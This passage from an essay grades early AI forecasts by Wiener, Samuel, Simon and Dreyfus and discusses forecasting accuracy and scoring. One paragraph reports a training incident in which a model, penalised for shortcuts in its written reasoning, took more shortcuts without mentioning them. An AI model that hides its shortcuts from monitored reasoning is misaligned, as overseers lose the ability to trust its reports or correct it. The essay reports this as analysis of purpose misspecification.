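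Wiener probably meant "with or without a war" when he wrote "under any condition", since the phrase comes just before his remark about war. If he had meant that the outcome was bound to happen whatever anyone did, the defence would fail, but he would hardly have asked for a policy if he thought none could help.

His warning about nuclear weapons is harder to grade. In 1960 he thought it "quite in the cards" that learning machines would be used to program the pushing of the button. They would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning did not match what a country really wanted, a machine might win on points while destroying the country. No government is known to have given a learning machine the power to launch nuclear weapons, perhaps partly because many people shared Wiener's fear. The warning has therefore not been tested, and the absence of such a disaster is not evidence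 for or against it.

### A badly stated purpose

The passage AI researchers quote most often from the 1960 article is advice. Wiener wrote that if people start a machine that acts too fast for them to interfere, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. His example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles he can't sell before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

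Because advice is neither true nor false, a grader has to score the claim behind Wiener's warning. He wrote that "disastrous results are to be expected" wherever two very different agencies work together without fully communicating their purpose. The testable version is that serious harm will usually follow when the stated purpose differs from the real one, the machine pursues the stated one effectively, and nobody can intervene in time.

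A single case of harm would support the weak claim that this can happen. Testing the strong claim would require collecting many cases that meet the conditions, including those where nothing went wrong, and checking whether most ended badly.

Google described a recent example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google wanted fewer shortcuts, but the penalty partly rewarded silence about them. The first two of Wiener's conditions held, but the third did not, because Google found the mistake. It reported no disaster. The incident therefore supports the weak claim but doesn't test the strong one.

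A related forecast in the same article has done better. Wiener wrote, without hedging, that automatic programming removes from the designer's mind "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which a machine reaches its conclusions. This was only partly true of the programs of 1960, whose rules people could still read, but it describes large language models well, since their developers cannot trace most of the steps that lead to an answer. The forecast has no date, so it could never have failed outright, but few people in 1960 expected engineers to build machines they did not understand.

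### Samuel's rebuttal

Wiener's main evidence in 1960 was a program that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel. Samuel replied in *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, and it has no will. He argued that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules.

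Samuel's claims have the same defects as Wiener's. Whether a machine has a will depends on the definition, so no experiment with checkers could settle it. His claim that nothing comes out of a machine that was not put in can be read in two ways. If "put in" includes the learning rule and everything that follows from it, no machine could be a counterexample and the claim is empty. If it means only the knowledge a programmer supplies, Samuel's program had already refuted the claim, because it worked out for itself how to weight the features of a position.

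Samuel also wrote that a machine "will not and cannot" do these things until someone has instructed it how to proceed. This was true of almost every program in 1960 but is false of language models, whose developers choose the training material and the goal without writing out the steps. Because he gave no date for his claim that machines cannot do this, events could refute it but never confirm it.

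Samuel's point about subsidiary intentions is the strongest part of his reply, but it doesn't contradict Wiener's main warning. The bottle factory has no will of its own, and it bankrupts its owner because it does what its programmer specified. Samuel's argument does count against Wiener's remark in the same article that the catastrophe of machines dominating people "comes nearer and nearer", although even there Wiener reasoned more about efficiency and intelligence than about rebellion.

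In his 1962 article *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". This was correct about the programs of 1962, but as a forecast it has no deadline, and a grader would have to decide how much harm counts as a threat.

In his 1981 comments, Samuel returned to Wiener and discussed a paper from 1952. Wiener was much calmer in that paper, and saw no reason why the age of the machine should not be one of great prosperity, provided people put themselves before their means of production. Samuel thought Wiener had wrongly ruled out some uses of computers, especially in storing and processing information. He also said that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". Samuel's verdict on unemployment was fair in 1981, but it was unfair to say that Wiener grew more alarmed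 after the 1952 paper, because he had made his most extreme forecasts of unemployment in 1949 and 1950.

### What later judges read

Later writers disagree about whether Wiener was right mostly because they judge different passages. Those who think he was wrong tend to cite his warning about unemployment. Bailey, in *Were the Luddites right?*, quoted Wiener's letter to Reuther and concluded that the mass unemployment "did not occur". He dated the letter to 1948 instead of 1949, but the error doesn't affect his conclusion.

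Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* went further and declared that Wiener's prophecies "didn't come true". Its main evidence includes an essay he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949 but never published. The article presents the essay's phrase "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" as a flat prediction. BeyondTHC quotes the whole sentence, which starts with "If we combine" and makes the cruelty depend on joining the new machines to the way factories already valued people. The article's general verdict also covers the essay's warning that machines will do what people ask even when people should have asked for something else, and that warning has held up well.

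Wiener's admirers usually cite claims without dates. Bynum credits him with "impressive foresight" for seeing that the new science had enormous social and ethical implications, a claim that could hardly have failed. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on LessWrong, found a strong overlap with modern concerns about AI risk, relying on Wiener's examples of the war game and the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. Heims judged in 1988 that Wiener's comments were "on the whole prophetic", and singled out his expectation that the next big technologies would be in communication, computation and organisation. That is a better reason to praise Wiener than Bynum's, because someone in 1950 could reasonably have bet on atomic power instead.

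The unemployment passage can count for or against Wiener, depending on how much of it a writer quotes. Language Log includes his estimate of ten to twenty years, so readers can see that the deadline has passed. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by pioneer of cybernetics Norbert Wiener* quotes only the comparison with slave labour, changes "conditions" to "consequences", and presents the quote as foreshadowing today's worries about jobs.

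In *Possible Minds*, a collection of essays on AI that starts from Wiener's work, Lloyd (2019) called *The Human Use of Human Beings* both "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong". Among other things, he praised its warning that democracies endanger themselves when they fight totalitarianism with its own weapons. This praise concerns politics more than machines, and it fits the first edition better, because the second omits most of the closing pages in which Wiener accused America of doing this. A systems-thinking blogger who reposted the opening of Lloyd's essay, under the title *Norbert Wiener's Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever* (Lloyd, 2019), wondered whether Lloyd had misunderstood what Wiener meant by "control". In cybernetics the word covers any regulation by feedback, including a thermostat's, so a reader who takes it to mean domination will find more warnings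 in the book than Wiener put there.

In the same collection, the computer scientist Stuart Russell took the title of his essay, *The Purpose Put into the Machine*, from the 1960 article. Russell and Bailey can both be right, because Russell was writing about a conditional warning with no deadline, while Bailey was writing about a forecast whose deadline had passed.

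## Whether the cautious did better than the optimists

Simon has the better record if only dated forecasts count, and Wiener usually has the better one if undated forecasts count too. To compare them fairly, a grader has to apply the same rules to both:

- Count only forecasts about the future, and count a repeated forecast once.
- Leave out bare possibilities, opinions taken from other people, and conditional predictions whose conditions nobody has clearly met.
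- Give an undated forecast twenty years, the longest period either man named.
- Treat an unproven forecast as a miss.

In this table, each pair of verdicts gives the literal reading first and the charitable reading second. A forecast is "easy" if it was already true, or if someone who expected no change would also have made it.

| Forecast | Kind | True at the deadline? | True by 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
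| **Simon:** computer chess champion | Dated | No / No | No / Yes |
| Important new theorem | Dated | No / No | Yes / Yes |
| Music of aesthetic value | Dated, easy | No / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| Most psychological theories as programs | Dated | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| Machines capable of any work | Dated | No / No | No / No |
| People keep an advantage in some jobs | Dated, easy | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
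| Machines handle the full range of human problems | Undated | No / No | No / Yes |
| **Wiener:** unemployment worse than the 1930s | Dated | No / No | No / No |
| Automatic factories | Dated | No / Yes | No / Yes |
| Computer memory in gene-like substances | Dated | No / No | No / Yes |
| Control computers for a few thousand dollars | Undated | No / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| Vacuum tubes standard in control equipment | Undated, easy | No / No | No / No |
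| Small shops do without such machines | Undated, easy | Yes / Yes | No / No |
| Designers lose track of how programs reach results | Undated | No / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| Machines beat their makers at chess | Undated | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| Perfect chess stays out of reach | Undated, easy | Yes / Yes | Yes / Yes |

Some of these verdicts are debatable, especially the charitable ones that give credit for near misses. The totals are:

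| Rule | All forecasts | Dated only | Without the easy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, at the deadline | Simon 1 of 7, Wiener 3 of 9 | Simon 1 of 6, Wiener 0 of 3 | Simon 0 of 5, Wiener 1 of 6 |
| Charitable, at the deadline | Simon 3 of 7, Wiener 6 of 9 | Simon 3 of 6, Wiener 1 of 3 | Simon 1 of 5, Wiener 4 of 6 |
| Literal, by 2026 | Simon 3 of 7, Wiener 4 of 9 | Simon 3 of 6, Wiener 0 of 3 | Simon 1 of 5, Wiener 3 of 6 |
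| Charitable, by 2026 | Simon 6 of 7, Wiener 6 of 9 | Simon 5 of 6, Wiener 2 of 3 | Simon 4 of 5, Wiener 5 of 6 |

The rule about dates matters most. Every forecast that Wiener gets right on a literal reading is undated, so Simon leads in every row of the middle column.

The other choices affect who leads when all the forecasts count. On a charitable reading, Wiener leads at the deadline but Simon leads by 2026, because Simon's chess and theorem forecasts came true late. On a literal reading, Wiener leads in 2026 by 44 per cent to 43, only because no computer has formally held the world chess title.

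Leaving out the easy forecasts is a crude way to weight by difficulty, and it puts Wiener ahead in every row, though only by 83 per cent to 80 in the last. A finer scale would need estimates of how hard each forecast seemed at the time, and hindsight makes those estimates unreliable.

### The case for each man

The tables leave out Wiener's most admired warning, that a machine may pursue the purpose its makers stated instead of the one they intended. The warning is conditional, and the full condition has not clearly been met. But he described this kind of failure in 1960, and developers of AI systems now run into milder versions of it. He also expected designers to lose track of how their programs reach conclusions, while Samuel insisted that a machine produces nothing that people have not put into it. Readers who took Wiener seriously would have known to look for both problems.

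The objection is that Wiener took little risk of being wrong, because he didn't say how often such failures would happen or how soon. His most concrete economic forecast, about unemployment, was badly wrong.

Simon took risks by stating his forecasts so plainly that Dreyfus could name the month when they could be checked. He was also right that machines could beat the best chess players and prove important new theorems, which many of his contemporaries doubted.

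However, those two forecasts came true about thirty years late, and the dates were a large part of his claim. A company that had planned in 1958 for machines of that ability by 1967 would have wasted its money. Giving full credit for late successes also rewards anyone who predicts a possible invention, however absurd the date.

*Futurism's Track Record*, an informal post based on reading many old technology predictions, reports its author's impression that futurists are fairly good at judging what will be technically feasible, often too optimistic about when, and poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences. This pattern fits both Simon, who wrote mostly about what machines would be able to do, and Wiener, who wrote more about what they would do to society. If social consequences are harder to predict, as Arb's results for the science-fiction writers also suggest, Wiener's failures may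 reflect his choice of subject more than his temperament.

Wiener was pessimistic about consequences, but calling him cautious is misleading. He said it was "perfectly clear" that mass unemployment would follow, and he expected automatic factories within twenty years. Shannon is a better example of caution because he made modest forecasts with short deadlines.

### Why two people cannot settle it

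Suppose a grader finds that one man got 5 forecasts right out of 8 and the other got 2 out of 8. The gap looks large, but Fisher's exact test shows how easily it could be chance. There are seven hits among the 16 forecasts, and 11,440 ways to choose which seven are hits. In 1,800 of those ways, the first man gets five or more of them, and in another 1,800 the second man does. The chance of a gap at least this large is therefore

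3,600 / 11,440 = 0.31.

If the two were equally good, a gap this size would still appear almost a third of the time. The real records are also inconclusive. The strongest result among the twelve comparisons above, 4 of 6 against 1 of 5, has a 0.24 probability of arising by chance in the same way. If the two in the example had made 24 forecasts each with the same success rates, the probability would fall to about 0.02.

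Even that calculation is too generous, because it treats each forecast as a separate test. Simon's chess and theorem forecasts both assumed that search guided by rules of thumb would improve quickly, so one mistake could sink both. Wiener's unemployment forecast depended on his forecast of automatic factories. If n forecasts have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

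n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With eight forecasts and a correlation of 0.3, that is only 2.6.

More forecasts from Simon and Wiener would show which of them was the better forecaster, but not whether pessimists in general do better than optimists, because the sample would still be one pessimist and one optimist.

### Dreyfus's long success

The third record is that of Dreyfus, the best-known early sceptic. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues assessed his 1965 report and called its predictions "astoundingly prescient". He expected the optimism of 1965 to fade and decent chess computers to remain a long way off. He argued that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, and that people rely on context and unconscious processes to recognise objects. He also noticed a cycle in AI research, in which early success led to lofty claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment.

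Armstrong and colleagues found that Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons, but that he pushed his predictions too far. He suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities, in which case nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. He thought researchers would have to consider non-digital machines in the long run. Dreyfus later denied having said that AI was impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues set this denial aside because the 1965 text strongly suggests a limit.

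By 2014, digital computers could beat everyone at chess and produce understandable translations. Today's language models, which also run on digital computers, handle ambiguity and context far better. Dreyfus was therefore right about the next few decades but wrong about what would eventually happen, which is close to the reverse of Simon's record. A grader in 1985 would have put Dreyfus well ahead, but one in 2026 who ignores dates would favour Simon.

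Readers in 1965 had little reason to trust Dreyfus over the optimists, but Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his predictions proved more reliable than those of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. The organisers, McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, proposed that ten people spend two months on the subject. They expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. They had relevant experience (Rochester had designed an important IBM computer) and had divided the work sensibly, whereas Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in computing.

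They don't recommend trusting outsiders, whose predictions are usually wrong. We also can't infer much about other sceptics from Dreyfus's success, as Taube's weaker attack on AI shows. Luu quotes another confident sceptic, Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who forecast that there was "no chance" of the iPhone gaining significant market share.

### Optimists, pessimists and people with one big idea

Larger samples don't support the idea that pessimists are more accurate. The best-known evidence comes from Tetlock's long study of political experts, described here from two second-hand accounts. A summary of his 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, reports that the study covered 284 experts and 28,000 forecasts, and that optimists did no better or worse than pessimists. Bayesian Investor's *Expert Political Judgment* (2006), a review of Tetlock's book about the study, instead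 interprets the results as showing that optimists tended to be more accurate.

How the experts thought mattered more. Tetlock borrowed the terms "hedgehog", for someone who applies one big idea to everything, and "fox", for someone who combines many smaller ideas and doubts grand theories. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes were better calibrated and better at telling events that would happen from those that would not. When events contradicted their predictions, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19 per cent.

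Some hedgehogs foresaw the civil war in Yugoslavia or Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, but hedgehogs also predicted a global depression and nuclear attacks by developing countries.

Simon and Wiener are hard to classify as hedgehogs or foxes. Simon applied the idea of thought as a search through possibilities to chess, mathematics and psychology. Wiener applied feedback to guns, brains, factories and whole societies. Both look like hedgehogs, although Wiener was more like a fox when he declined to make his own forecast about master-level chess. Tetlock's results are therefore a reason to be wary of both men's forecasts.

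Luu's informal review of futurists supports the same conclusion. People who relied on a few big ideas, such as coming environmental doom or endless economic growth, generally predicted badly. He lists both seeing only the downside of technology and seeing only the upside as sources of error. Correcting for earlier futurists' mistakes didn't help much either. The physicist Gerard O'Neill noticed that they had underestimated spaceflight, so he predicted many space colonies by about 2010. Luu found none of O'Neill's checkable predictions correct. The more accurate forecasters in his review knew their subjects in depth and were usually hard on their own mistakes.

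### Being right about something extreme

A correct forecast of a rare event can be a sign of poor judgement. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) showed this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. The economists with the best overall records stayed close to the consensus, while those who had correctly predicted an extreme outcome tended to do worse.

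The forecaster Sung Won Sohn correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected it to stay low. He attributed his forecast to a visit to a jeans manufacturer who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* reports that in the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 forecasters.

Careful forecasters rarely predict extreme outcomes, because such outcomes are rare. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang as saying that people who overreact to signals are more likely to predict them. Suppose 90 careful forecasters each predict a crash 2 per cent of the time, 10 reckless ones predict it 30 per cent of the time, and none of them has any special insight. When a crash comes, about 1.8 careful forecasters and 3 reckless ones will have predicted it, so the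 reckless ones, a tenth of the group, make up more than 60 per cent of those who were right.

This is a good reason to check the rest of a celebrated forecaster's record. Wiener correctly predicted programs that their designers do not understand, but this looks less like special insight beside his failed forecasts about unemployment and computer memory. Denrell and Fang, however, studied short-term forecasts that many people made on the same questions, and nobody has a comparable set for AI in 1960. Their result is a reason to give less credit for a single bold success, but it does not show that the success was luck.

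### Accuracy and usefulness

A warning can be worth heeding even if it will probably turn out to be false. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cost L, and a precaution costs C and prevents a share r of the damage. The precaution is worth taking when

p > C / (rL).

If a precaution costs 1 and would prevent half the damage from a disaster costing 100, it is worth taking when the chance of disaster is above 2 per cent. Someone who gives twenty such warnings, each with a 5 per cent chance of being right, will be right about once. Heeding all twenty costs 20 and saves 50 on average. Judged by a hit rate of 1 in 20, this person would look like a terrible forecaster, although the advice was good.

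The same warnings would be bad advice if each precaution cost 10, because heeding them all would cost 200 to save 50. Wiener's advice to check a machine's purpose before starting it usually takes little effort to follow, so people should follow it even if they think failure unlikely. But suppressing automation completely, one of the options he gave Reuther, would have meant giving up decades of cheaper goods, so it needed much stronger evidence.

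An optimistic forecast can be useful even when it is unlikely to come true. A research funder might reasonably back Simon's work on theorem proving even if it had only a 5 per cent chance of success, provided success would be valuable enough.

People who take a rare disaster seriously can also get worse scores under ordinary scoring. In 1997 Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average of 11 per cent and the others 18 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists had better Brier scores on their 10- and 25-year forecasts, 0.01 against 0.06. If there had been a nuclear war in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, 0.85 against 0.73.

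For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it a 1 per cent chance scores 4.6, twice as bad as the 2.3 for someone who said 10 per cent. Their Brier scores would be much closer, at 0.98 and 0.81. But as long as no disaster happens, the logarithmic score still favours the person who said 1 per cent, so it cannot identify who is good at warning of disasters during a quiet period.

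Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs defended their false alarms as "the right mistake", arguing that it is better to be safe than sorry. Collins reports that the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes after Tetlock adjusted the scoring to allow for this. People who warn of disasters can also mislead themselves by imagining too many ways for things to go wrong. When Tetlock's experts split a question, such as whether Canada would break up, into detailed scenarios, the foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09 on average instead of 1.

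A forecaster who thinks a disaster unlikely but serious should give an honest probability and argue that it is high enough to justify precautions. Wiener could have told Reuther that he saw a one-in-ten chance of mass unemployment and that the unions should prepare for it anyway. The low unemployment of the 1960s would not have shown that this advice was bad.
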